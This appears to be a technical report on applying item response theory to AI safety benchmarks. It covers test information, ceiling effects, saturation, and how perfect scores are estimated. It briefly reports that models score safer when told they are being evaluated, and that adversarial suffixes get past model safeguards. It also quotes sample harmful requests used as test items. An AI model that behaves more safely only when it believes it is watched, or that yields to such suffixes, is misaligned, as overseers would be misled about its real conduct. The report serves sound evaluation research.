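# Test information at trait extremes: ceiling effects and range restriction in measures of AI dispositions

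## Disposition tests and the item response model

A disposition test measures what an AI model tends to do in a certain kind of situation, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, flatters users or deceives them. The result is usually a safety score, the share of questions on which the model responded safely. Most models that have gone through safety training score near the top of such tests, which creates two separate problems. A ceiling effect arises when the test has no questions hard enough to tell the models apart. Range restriction arises when the models differ so little that correlations and similar statistics are smaller than they would be in a more varied group. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for school and aptitude tests, helps to separate the two problems because it describes each test-taker's response to each question instead of starting from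 the total score.

Suppose that two chat models each respond safely to 99 of the 100 harmful requests in a test. We cannot tell from these scores whether the models are equally safe. The two models may have failed on different requests. The requests may also have been so blunt that almost any model with safety training would refuse them, in which case a very safe model and a barely adequate one would get the same score. To say more, we need an account of how a model's tendency and the wording of a request together produce a response.

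### Disposition and capability

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. This report calls a propensity a disposition. A model that can write working malware but almost never does so on request is both more capable and safer than one that agrees to every such request but produces code that does not run.

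Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, make the distinction testable. They use "disposition" more widely, for both capabilities and propensities, and compare both to the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even on a shelf because it would break if struck hard enough. Capabilities show in how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while propensities show in how it varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, whether the prompt presents the harmful act as justified, and whether anything hints that someone is watching. On this account, a score from one fixed set of prompts samples the disposition at a few settings of the incentives and leaves behaviour at other settings unknown.

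In practice, disposition tests mix tendency with skill. A model that cannot follow a long and devious prompt may look safe only because it did not understand it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) count this among the faults of existing tests in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They keep the questions in their own tests easy, so that a wrong choice reflects a tendency rather than a lack of skill.

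### Three kinds of instrument

The oldest format is the self-report questionnaire, which comes from personality psychology. The model reads a statement such as "I tell people what they want to hear" and rates its agreement from 1 to 5. Questionnaires take few resources to run, but they collect descriptions of behaviour rather than observations of it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that "what would you do" questions are asked outside any situation with consequences, so researchers need separate evidence that the answers reflect how the model behaves.

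Refusal benchmarks record behaviour directly. A typical item is a request like "Write a text message that will trick my grandmother into sending me her bank password." The safe response is to decline. A judge, which may be a search for set phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model, marks the response 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Some benchmarks instead use harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, for which the rewarded response is to help.

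In a behavioural scenario, the test scores which option the model chooses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a simple example in which a system must take the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot held $200, only a strong preference would. The battery by Romero and colleagues uses the same format for 28 propensities, in settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item has one option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and a distractor that is wrong for some other reason.

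### The two-parameter logistic model

All three formats produce a table of ones and zeros (or ratings that one can reduce to them), with a row for each model and a column for each question. Item response theory explains this table with one number per row and, in the version used here, two per column.

The number for the row is the latent trait, written θ (theta). Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, describes a latent trait as something that people can talk about and recognise but cannot measure directly, the way they measure height or weight. His examples are reading ability and arithmetic ability; here the trait is a disposition such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. An item is one question, prompt or scenario together with its rule for scoring the response. An item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of giving the safe response,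 so difficulty is on the same scale as the trait. Its discrimination, a, describes how sharply that chance changes with θ near b.

The direction of the scale is a convention. In this report, a higher θ means a safer disposition, unless a study scores the other way. A hard item is therefore one on which even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely, whether or not it takes intellectual effort. Many studies call θ "ability", a term carried over from educational testing.

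The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) connects the three numbers:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 1 as θ rises above b and 0 as θ falls below it. Baker notes that the slope of the curve at its midpoint is a/4, and that in practice trait levels and difficulties mostly lie between −3 and +3.

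Suppose two items have the same discrimination, a = 1.5. The easy item, with b = −2, might be a blunt request for help with a crime. The hard item, with b = 2, might hide the same request inside a plausible professional task. For a model at θ = 1, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 on the easy item, which gives a response probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)) = 0.989. On the hard item, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(1.5)) = 0.18. For a model at θ = 3, the same calculation gives 0.999 on the easy item and 0.82 on the hard one.

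| Chance of a safe response | Model at θ = 1 | Model at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item (b = −2) | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Hard item (b = 2) | 0.18 | 0.82 |

On 100 items like the easy one, the first model would average about 99 safe responses and the second just under 100. The first would score 99 or 100 about 70% of the time. On 100 items like the hard one, they would average 18 and 82. So two models that both score 99% can be far apart on the trait, and whether a test reveals the difference depends on how difficult its items are. The next section quantifies this dependence as test information.

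Under the 2PL, two models with the same score on the same items can get different estimates of θ. The estimate depends on the responses only through a weighted sum, in which each safe response is weighted by its item's discrimination. If one model's only failure was on an item with a = 2 and the other's was on an item with a = 0.5, the first model gets the lower estimate. The difficulty of the failed items doesn't affect this comparison. If all items discriminate equally, as the one-parameter or Rasch model assumes, models with equal scores get equal estimates, whichever items they failed.

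In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks need the second parameter, discrimination. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. They also tested a third parameter, which sets a floor under the chance of success and which test designers use to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It improved the fit only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and by only one of two criteria. The researchers suspect that a lenient judge passes some HarmBench responses whatever the model does.

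### What the model assumes

The 2PL assumes that models differ on the items because of a single trait, and that once θ is fixed, the response to one item carries no information about the response to another. Both assumptions can fail on safety tests. Benchmarks often contain the same request in several wordings, and a model that complies with one wording will probably comply with the next, so the 2PL counts ten near-copies as ten pieces of evidence when they provide little more than one. The single-trait assumption can fail because refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully turn out to be different traits, as a later section discusses.

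There is a third assumption in the shape of the curve: more of the trait always means a better chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reject it for many dispositions, where too much is as bad as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot, an overcautious one takes the sure $10, and only a system in between picks the best option. They therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit:

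P(success) = A · 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b_lower))) · 1/(1 + e^(−a(b_upper − θ)))

Here A is a constant that brings the peak up to 1, and a further adjustment to a keeps the chance near one half at each limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve is always 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL. The 2PL is a reasonable choice for a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, since refusing more can't lower the score. This is also a weakness of the benchmark, because a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

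Voudouris and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Most AI studies that use item response theory estimate difficulties and trait levels together from one table of responses, with no prior theory of what makes an item hard. A high b then means only that many models failed the item. Two items with equal b may be hard for unrelated reasons, and every estimate can change if someone adds stronger models to the table or drops weaker ones. They argue that a property of one system cannot depend on which other systems were tested. They exempt uses of item response theory that can predict difficulty from an item's content, as research on working memory does.

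The objection holds for absolute claims. Some of the shift is harmless, because each study sets the zero and unit of its scale from its own group of models, and items common to two studies can be used to link the scales. But linking works only if the items keep their relative difficulties from one group to the next, and they may not, since developers may train new models on the prompts that older models failed. A value of θ = 2 therefore shows where a model stands among the models in the study, but not whether it is safe enough for any particular use.

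### When the test-taker is a model

Psychometricians call whoever answers a test the respondent. This is obvious when a person takes the test, but with an AI model the respondent may be the bare trained network, the network with particular sampling settings and a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), or a full product with filters. Voudouris and colleagues treat these as different subjects with different dispositions. Similarly, a glass in a padded box is as fragile as before, but a test on the box measures the glass and the padding together.

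System prompts can have a large effect on the estimate of θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models system prompts that told them they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. When the instruction covered every item, the estimate rose by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94. On an item with a = 1, a rise of 1.69 can take a model's chance of a safe response from 50% to 84%.

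Responses also vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sampled at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice, and repeated the same items with some of the models. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, the typical model's results differed between runs on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, they differed on 25%, partly because the judge applies a threshold to a similarity score, so small changes in wording can change the result. Even the 2.8% rate is larger than the one percentage point between a model that scores 99% and a perfect score.

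Calibration means estimating the item parameters from the responses of a set of models, called the cohort. The cohorts in the studies here have between 29 and 192 models, while human tests commonly draw on thousands of people. If an item happens to split a small cohort perfectly, with every safer model passing and every less safe one failing, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To measure the effect of small cohorts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split theirs in half at random and calibrated each half separately. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and 38% on HarmBench. After they added statistical priors that pull extreme values back, the shares rose to 68% and 76%.

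The models are also not independent draws from a population. Of the 192 in that cohort, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 come from Mistral AI. Counts by developer understate how closely the models are related, because the cohort also includes models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that build on Meta's Llama. Two catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names. The effective number of respondents is therefore smaller than 192, though nobody has estimated by how much, and standard errors that treat the models as independent will be too small.

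### Two data sets

Much of the evidence in later sections comes from two calibrations published in 2026. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL separately to six benchmarks. They took existing results for four of them from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, and ran the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, on 29 models in a day for about $100. They scored every response as either safe (1) or unsafe (0). Where a judge had given grades, only the highest safety grade counted as safe, so mild and complete lapses both scored 0.

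Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own responses, one per model and item, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Their eight benchmarks contain 5,255 items. They removed items without usable answers and items on which all models scored the same, which left 5,067. The cohort has up to 192 models, from small open ones with a billion parameters to proprietary systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Analyses across benchmarks use the 169 models with responses on all eight, and analyses of the underlying traits use the 134 with a valid score on every item.

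| Data set | Benchmark | What the items test | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spagliardi and colleagues | AIR-Bench 2024 | harmful requests in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 |
| | Anthropic Red Team | adversarial dialogues written by people | 77 | 1,000 |
| | HarmBench | harmful requests | 77 | 400 |
| | SimpleSafetyTests | harmful requests in five areas | 77 | 100 |
| | SafetyBench | multiple-choice safety questions | 29 | 11,435 |
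| | WMDP (biology) | hazardous knowledge | 29 | 1,273 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | AdvBench | harmful requests | up to 192 | 520 |
| | HarmBench | harmful requests | up to 192 | 296 |
| | SORRY-Bench | harmful requests | up to 192 | 438 |
| | Do-Not-Answer | harmful requests | up to 192 | 802 |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | harmful requests in altered styles | up to 192 | 676 |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | harmless requests that look harmful | up to 192 | 1,318 |
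| | Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | up to 192 | 200 |
| | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | up to 192 | 817 |

A high θ needs careful interpretation on two of the benchmarks. WMDP consists of biology questions, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe, so a high θ means that a model tends to answer incorrectly. This makes θ closer to a reversed capability score than to a measure of disposition. On OR-Bench-Hard, a high θ means that a model seldom refuses harmless requests, which it can achieve by refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

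Every item in both data sets is a single exchange, with no tools or long tasks. The two projects also partly overlap. Both had support from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring programme for AI safety, and both include HarmBench. Konstantinos Voudouris, the first author of the objection to data-driven item response theory, is a senior author on the larger project.

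## Test information: where a test measures precisely

In the previous section's example, easy items barely separated two models that hard items separated well. Test information quantifies this difference as the precision with which a set of items measures θ at a given trait level, and it converts directly into a standard error. Calculating it requires only the item parameters, so it can be computed even for trait levels that no model in the cohort has reached.

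### Information from one item

An item tells us more about θ when the chance of a safe response changes quickly with θ and when the response varies little by chance. Write P for the chance of a safe response. Under the 2PL, the slope of P at any trait level is aP(1 − P), which gives the midpoint slope of a/4 when P is one half. A response scored 1 or 0 has a variance of P(1 − P). The statistician Allan Birnbaum defined an item's information as the squared slope divided by the variance, a definition that Samejima, in *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing*, sets out for psychometricians:

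I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The same formula comes out of the likelihood, which is the probability that a model at a given θ would produce the observed response. Statisticians work with its logarithm:

1. If the response is safe, the log-likelihood is log P, and its slope with respect to θ is a(1 − P).
2. If the response is unsafe, the log-likelihood is log(1 − P), and its slope is −aP.
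3. Both cases fit one expression, a(u − P), where u is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one.
4. As θ rises, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope a(u − P) falls at the rate a²P(1 − P).

The rate in step 4 is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call Fisher information. The stronger the curvature for a whole test, the narrower the peak, and the smaller the range of trait levels that fits the responses well.

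P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when P = 1/2, so information peaks at θ = b, where it equals a²/4. Far from b, one factor is close to 1 and the other is close to e^(−a|θ − b|), so information is roughly a²·e^(−a|θ − b|). With a = 1.5, this approximation is 10% too high two units from b and 2% too high three units away. Each further unit divides the information by about 4.5.

High discrimination makes an item's information peak taller but narrower. An item with a = 3 has a peak of 2.25, four times the 0.56 of an item with a = 1.5. Beyond about 1.1 units from b, however, the less discriminating item gives more information. At two units, it gives 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the more discriminating item.

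Published information values depend on whether the formula multiplies a by a scaling factor of 1.7. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, includes the factor and reports a peak of 1.63 for an item with a = 1.5. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, used it to bring the logistic curve within 0.01 of the older normal-distribution curve. For the same stated value of a, the factor multiplies peak information by 2.89. The formulas here leave it out.

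### Adding items

Because the 2PL treats responses as independent once θ is fixed, the likelihood of a whole set of responses is the product of the likelihoods of the single responses. Their logarithms add up, and so do the curvatures. Test information is the sum of the item informations:

I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

SE(θ) = 1/√I(θ)

The second formula is based on a large-sample result. As a test gets longer, the distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate (the θ that makes the observed responses most probable) approaches a normal distribution centered on the true value, with variance 1/I(θ).

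A test might have 20 items, each with a = 1.5 and b = −1. The items could be fairly blunt harmful requests that a model somewhat below the middle of the scale declines half the time.

| Model's θ | Chance of a safe response | Information per item | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 11.25 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.336 | 6.71 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.102 | 2.03 | 0.70 |
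| 2 | 0.989 | 0.024 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 3.00 |

A standard error of 3.00 is half the width of the usual scale from −3 to +3. To bring the standard error down to 0.30 at θ = 2, the test would need 460 items of the same kind, and at θ = 3 it would need about 2,000. A test of twenty items with b = 3 would reach 0.30 at θ = 3. Tan shows that a test can also have two information peaks if its items form an easy cluster and a hard cluster.

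The amount of information needed depends on the decision. Samejima asks how precise an estimate must be to place a respondent on the correct side of a cut-off on the trait scale. To do so with about 98% confidence, the test needs a standard error no larger than half the distance between the respondent and the cut-off. If that distance is one unit, the test must supply information of 4, and the 20 items supply that much only between about θ = −2.5 and θ = 0.5. If the distance is half a unit, the test must supply information of 16, which is more than the items supply anywhere on the scale.

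The judge's errors also have their largest effect at the top of the scale, because very safe models have so few real lapses that the judge's mistakes outnumber them. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as unsafe, the chance of a safe score never exceeds 0.98. Tan gives the information formula for an item response model with such an upper limit. By that formula (without the scaling factor), the standard error hardly changes at θ = −1 but rises from 1.43 to 2.4 at θ = 2.

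The calculation treats the item parameters as known. In the documentation of dexter, a test-analysis package, the developers redraw one information curve many times to reflect uncertainty in the parameters. The curve keeps its shape but visibly shifts, even with 5,753 respondents. AI cohorts are far smaller. Because information depends on a², an error in discrimination produces a proportionally larger error in information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination dropped to 28% of the first estimate among the apparently best AdvBench items, which would cut an item's peak information to 8% of its first estimate.

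Near-duplicate items also inflate the calculated information. If the 20 items were ten requests in two wordings each, and every model responded the same way to both wordings, the true information would be half the calculated amount. The standard error at θ = −1 would be 0.42, not 0.30.

### Why a reliability coefficient hides the curve

Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from true differences between respondents rather than measurement error. Test developers often report it as a single coefficient for the whole test, most commonly Cronbach's alpha, which they calculate from the variances of the item scores and the total score.

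If a cohort's trait levels are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, alpha on the 20-item test would be about 0.88. Most researchers would consider that good, even though the standard error is ten times as large at θ = 3 as at θ = −1. The poor measurement above θ = 2 has little effect on alpha because only about 2% of the cohort lies there.

Alpha also changes with the group. If the cohort had the same spread but a mean of 2, alpha would fall to about 0.69 on the same items. Samejima notes that any test, however refined, has zero reliability if all respondents have the same true score. A poorly built test can look reliable in a group with very large differences. She argues that the standard error should be the main index of a test's dependability because, unlike alpha, it doesn't depend on who took the test.

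Verstralen, Bechger and Maris (2001), in *The Combined Use of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, connect the two approaches. When a test reports maximum-likelihood estimates of θ, they approximate the reliability of the estimates as

reliability ≈ σ² / (σ² + 1/Ī)

where σ² is the variance of θ in the group and Ī is the test information averaged over the group. For the cohort centred on 0, Ī is 6.3 and the formula gives 0.86. The averaging hides the weak regions, because high information near θ = −1 makes up for low information near θ = 2. If one averages the error variances, 1/I(θ), instead of the information, the result is 0.73.

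Verstralen and colleagues also describe an item with a = 80, whose response curve is almost a vertical step. Its reliability is nearly perfect, since almost everyone above its difficulty passes and almost everyone below it fails. Its information is 1,600 at θ = b but less than 0.001 only 0.2 units away. Such an item would be excellent for deciding whether a model is above one threshold, but it couldn't separate two models on the same side of it.

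### Estimates for a perfect score

A model at trait level θ gives 20 safe responses out of 20 with probability P²⁰, which rises toward 1 as θ rises but never reaches it. Because no finite θ maximizes the probability of a perfect score, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. If one of the 20 responses is unsafe, the estimate is 0.96.

A perfect score still puts a lower limit on the trait. A model at θ = 0.2 would achieve one only about 5% of the time, so trait levels below that are unlikely. A perfect score does not set an upper limit, because its probability is already 80% at θ = 2 and rises only to 95% at θ = 3, so it does little to distinguish these two levels.

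A Bayesian estimate is finite because it combines the likelihood with a prior, the distribution of trait levels that the researcher assumes before seeing the responses. With a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable trait level after a perfect score is about 1.15. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 1.8. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's assumption. If the researcher reports the average of the resulting distribution instead of its peak, the two estimates are about 1.3 and 2.3.

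The prior matters much less where the items are informative. After 10 safe responses out of 20, the same two priors give estimates of −0.92 and −0.98.

Warm (1989), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory*, proposed an estimate that is finite for perfect scores and doesn't need an assumption about the group. Instead of maximising the likelihood, it maximises the likelihood multiplied by √I(θ). Because information falls towards zero at the extremes, the weight pulls the estimate back towards the region that the test measures well. When all the items have the same parameters, the result has a simple form, as dexter's *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020) demonstrates: add half a safe response to the score and one item to the length of the test. In the example, 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, which gives odds of 41 to 1 and an estimate of

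−1 + ln(41)/1.5 = 1.48

*The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction* uses another remedy for a 25-item test, replacing a perfect score of 25 with 24.7. Subtracting 0.3 from the perfect score in the 20-item test would give an estimate of 1.79.

| Method | 10 of 20 safe | 20 of 20 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1.00 | infinite |
| Bayesian, most probable value, prior SD 1 | −0.92 | 1.15 |
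| Bayesian, most probable value, prior SD 2 | −0.98 | 1.79 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | −1.00 | 1.48 |
| Maximum likelihood, perfect score reduced by 0.3 | −1.00 | 1.79 |

Warm's method reduces the bias of the maximum-likelihood estimate, but it can't add information that the responses don't contain. Every model with a perfect score gets the same estimate, 1.48, with a standard error of about 0.98. This estimate depends on the test's length as much as on the model. A perfect score would give 1.93 with 40 identical items and 2.54 with 100, which is reasonable because a longer run of safe responses is stronger evidence.

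Warm considered it an advantage that his weight depends only on the test, whereas a Bayesian who used different priors for two groups would give different estimates for the same responses. But the dexter developers point out that his weight is mathematically also a prior, the Jeffreys prior. For scores below the maximum, the choice of method usually matters little, since the two estimates usually differ by less than their standard error, as Linacre notes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*.

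### Graded responses

Pass/fail scoring gives each item one difficulty and so one peak of information. A judge could record more with a three-point scale that distinguishes full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. Samejima (1969) developed the theory for such items in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*. In the logistic version of her graded response model, each boundary between neighbouring grades has its own difficulty, and the chance of a response above the boundary follows the same S-shaped curve as in the 2PL.

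An item gives more information at trait levels where a model's grade is harder to predict. For a related graded model, Verstralen and colleagues show that an item's information is proportional to the variance of its score at a given θ. Pass/fail items follow the same rule, since P(1 − P) is the variance of a score of 1 or 0. An item with several grade boundaries has an uncertain grade at more trait levels, so its information can spread over a wider range.

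Which part of the range benefits depends on where the new boundary goes. Keep the 20 items and their boundary at b = −1, which separates safe from unsafe responses, and add a second boundary to each item in one of two places. The judge could divide the unsafe responses into mild and severe lapses, with a boundary at −3. Or the judge could divide the safe responses, for instance by separating clean refusals from refusals that give away a useful hint, with a boundary at 2. Under the graded response model, the standard errors are:

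| Model's θ | Pass/fail | Unsafe responses divided | Safe responses divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.39 |

Splitting unsafe responses into finer grades makes measurement more precise for dangerous models but not for benign ones, which hardly ever give unsafe responses. Restoring the lower grades that Spagliardi and colleagues merged would therefore improve precision in the lower part of the scale, but separating the safest models would require finer distinctions within the highest grade.

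Dividing the safe responses raises I(θ) in the example only because the formula assumes that the extra boundary marks a real difference in the same trait. If the judge assigns the finer grades inconsistently, or if clean refusals reflect a model's writing style instead of its safety, the calculated gain is false.

### Accuracy in short tests and at the extremes

Samejima, who had recommended the standard error over reliability, later questioned how well it describes actual errors. The formula SE = 1/√I is exact only as the number of items grows without limit, so it is an approximation for any real test. In her earlier article, she had compared simulated estimates with the normal distribution that the formula predicts. The fit was fairly good in five examples, with test information ranging from about 7 to 22. She acknowledged that deciding how much information the approximation needs involves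 subjective judgement.

Samejima (1994), in *Some Critical Observations of the Test Information Function*, simulated tests of twenty lengths, from 10 to 200 items, at eight trait levels. She held the test information constant across a range of trait levels, so the formula predicted the same accuracy throughout. Based on the results, she recommended modifying the information function when researchers use it to measure accuracy, and she raised particular doubts about tests with fewer than about 50 items. *Cognitive Diagnosis Combined with Latent Trait Theory and Multiphase Responses* (Samejima, 1994) explained that the estimates approach the normal distribution at substantially different speeds at different trait levels.

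The 20-item example supports her objection. If a model at θ = 2 took the test many times, it would score 20 in 80% of the tests, for a Warm's estimate of 1.48. It would score 19 in another 18%, for an estimate of 0.71, and in the remaining 2% the estimate would be 0.33 or lower. The estimates average 1.32, and their standard deviation is 0.33, much smaller than the standard error of 1.43 that the formula gives. But all of them are too low. Someone who repeated the test could easily mistake the consistency of the estimates for accuracy.

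Information is still a useful guide to where the test works. The typical error of Warm's estimate, combining bias and spread (the square root of the average squared error), is about 0.3 at θ = −1, 0.76 at θ = 2 and 1.57 at θ = 3. Information puts these trait levels in the correct order but gets the size of the error wrong at the top. In the range that Samejima's early simulations covered, where information is about 7 or more, we can reasonably read the standard error as a margin of error. Where information is below 1, the standard error is a sign that the test can't locate the model, and a simulation like the one above describes the errors better.

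### The choice of scale

Another objection concerns the trait scale. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in all six data sets he had available, and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale could remove this correlation. Because the transformation left the items and responses unchanged, the relation between difficulty and discrimination was partly a product of the scale.

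Lord could do this because responses determine the order of trait levels but not the distances between them. Birnbaum explains that for a single item, we can assign any increasing series of numbers to groups ordered from lowest to highest chance of success. This choice defines the scale, so only the curves of further items can be tested empirically. If we stretch one part of the scale, all the curves change, but the predicted responses stay the same.

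Changing the scale also changes the information. Where the new scale stretches distances on θ by a factor of k, the standard error is multiplied by k and the information is divided by k². This can turn the information curve upside down. For example, we could express the trait as P, the expected share of safe responses on the 20 items. The standard error is then √(P(1 − P)/20), which is 0.11 for a model at θ = −1 and 0.02 for a model at θ = 2. On this scale, the test seems most precise where it is least precise on the θ scale.

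On the percentage scale, a very safe model's score has a narrow margin of error, but very safe models also have nearly identical scores. The score may therefore be little help in comparing a model with others near the top.

Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one test has four times the information of another at a certain trait level, it still does after any smooth, increasing transformation, because both values are divided by the same k². The number of standard errors between two models doesn't change either. It is the sum, over tiny steps from one model to the other, of each step's width divided by the standard error at that point, and a transformation stretches both by the same factor. Samejima's report refers to a related constancy in the information from a single pass/fail item. For any item whose chance of success rises from 0 to 1, this sum over the whole scale is π, whatever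 the item's discrimination.

In the 20-item test, models at θ = −1 and θ = 0 are 3.1 standard errors apart, while models at θ = 2 and θ = 3 are only 0.5 apart. These figures rely on the large-sample formula, so they are rough at the top of the scale, but rescaling θ cannot increase them. Even a model with an infinitely high θ would be less than one standard error from a model at θ = 2.

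## Ceiling effects: when high scores stop separating models

A ceiling effect occurs when a test separates respondents poorly because their trait levels are above the range where its items are informative. It depends on both the items and the respondents. For example, a hundred blunt harmful requests may separate models with little safety training very well but barely separate recent chat models.

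The Anthropic Red Team benchmark became a poor match for models as they changed. Its dialogues come from people who tried in 2022 to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a database of test results, the original data record attacks on 12 configurations of those models. HELM Safety, the entry says, reuses the dialogues as a fixed set of items. The entry covers 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, the entry for a set of 100 blunt requests, also marks its benchmark as saturated.

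AI researchers usually call this "saturation". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to the maximum, for instance because the five best all score about 60%, they call it stagnation. They computed a saturation index for 60 text benchmarks, most of which measure capability, and found high or very high values for 29.

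The index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. This choice matters a great deal near the ceiling. Suppose the first model scores 0.999 on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 0.990. With the square root, the gap is half a standard error and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the gap is 2.7 standard errors and the index is below 0.001. In their sensitivity analysis, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when the full number of items was used, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar. The index is useful for finding benchmarks with crowded leaderboards, but it can't show whether two particular models differ.

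Whether a ceiling matters depends on the purpose of the test. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) included SimpleSafetyTests as a low bar that any safe model should clear. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in it except one, for an email persuading strangers to send the user money. A test with a ceiling can still catch such failures, but it is misleading when people use it to rank the models that pass or to conclude that those models are equally safe.

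### Ten identical models and ten different ones

In a hypothetical example, two groups of ten models take the 20-item test from the previous section (a = 1.5, b = −1). Every model in the first group has a trait level of 4, while trait levels in the second group are evenly spaced from 3 to 5. All twenty models get a perfect score. They then take a harder 20-item test with the same discrimination and b = 4.

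| | Ten identical models | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten get a perfect score on the easy test | 90% | 84% |
| Average score on the hard test | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of scores on the hard test | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Perfect scores on the easy test provide almost no evidence about which group contains identical models and which contains different ones, because such scores are likely in both. Repeating the easy test would help very little, since even the least safe of the twenty models fails only about one easy item in 400. On the hard test, the groups differ in the spread of their scores. Chance alone gives identical models a standard deviation of 2.2, while the different models vary about twice as much. If models' scores on harder items also vary no more than chance allows, that is evidence that the models are truly alike, but only over the range of trait levels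 those items cover.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) provides a similar comparison of real models, listing six models' scores from the October 2025 release of HELM Safety and, in a companion table, their scores on AIR-Bench.

| Model | Anthropic Red Team | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
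| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The scores span 0.04 on Anthropic Red Team but more than 0.5 on both HarmBench and AIR-Bench. HarmBench and AIR-Bench also rank the models in nearly the same order. Only Gemini and Llama swap places, and their scores are close on both. Chance would rarely produce that much agreement, so the six models seem to differ in ways that barely affect their Anthropic Red Team scores. Still, the two models that do worst on the other benchmarks also have the lowest scores on Anthropic Red Team.

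HarmBench and AIR-Bench contain different requests, so they may measure somewhat different dispositions. Kaiyom and colleagues came closer to changing difficulty alone. They gave nine models the HarmBench requests in plain form and again with an automatically generated suffix, a string of text that is meaningless to people but can break a model's safeguards. Scores fell by an average of 26%, but the drops varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88 and Claude 3 Haiku from 0.91 to 0.63. GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, which moved it ahead of Haiku. Resistance to such suffixes may be a separate trait, but a difference in topic can't explain these results.

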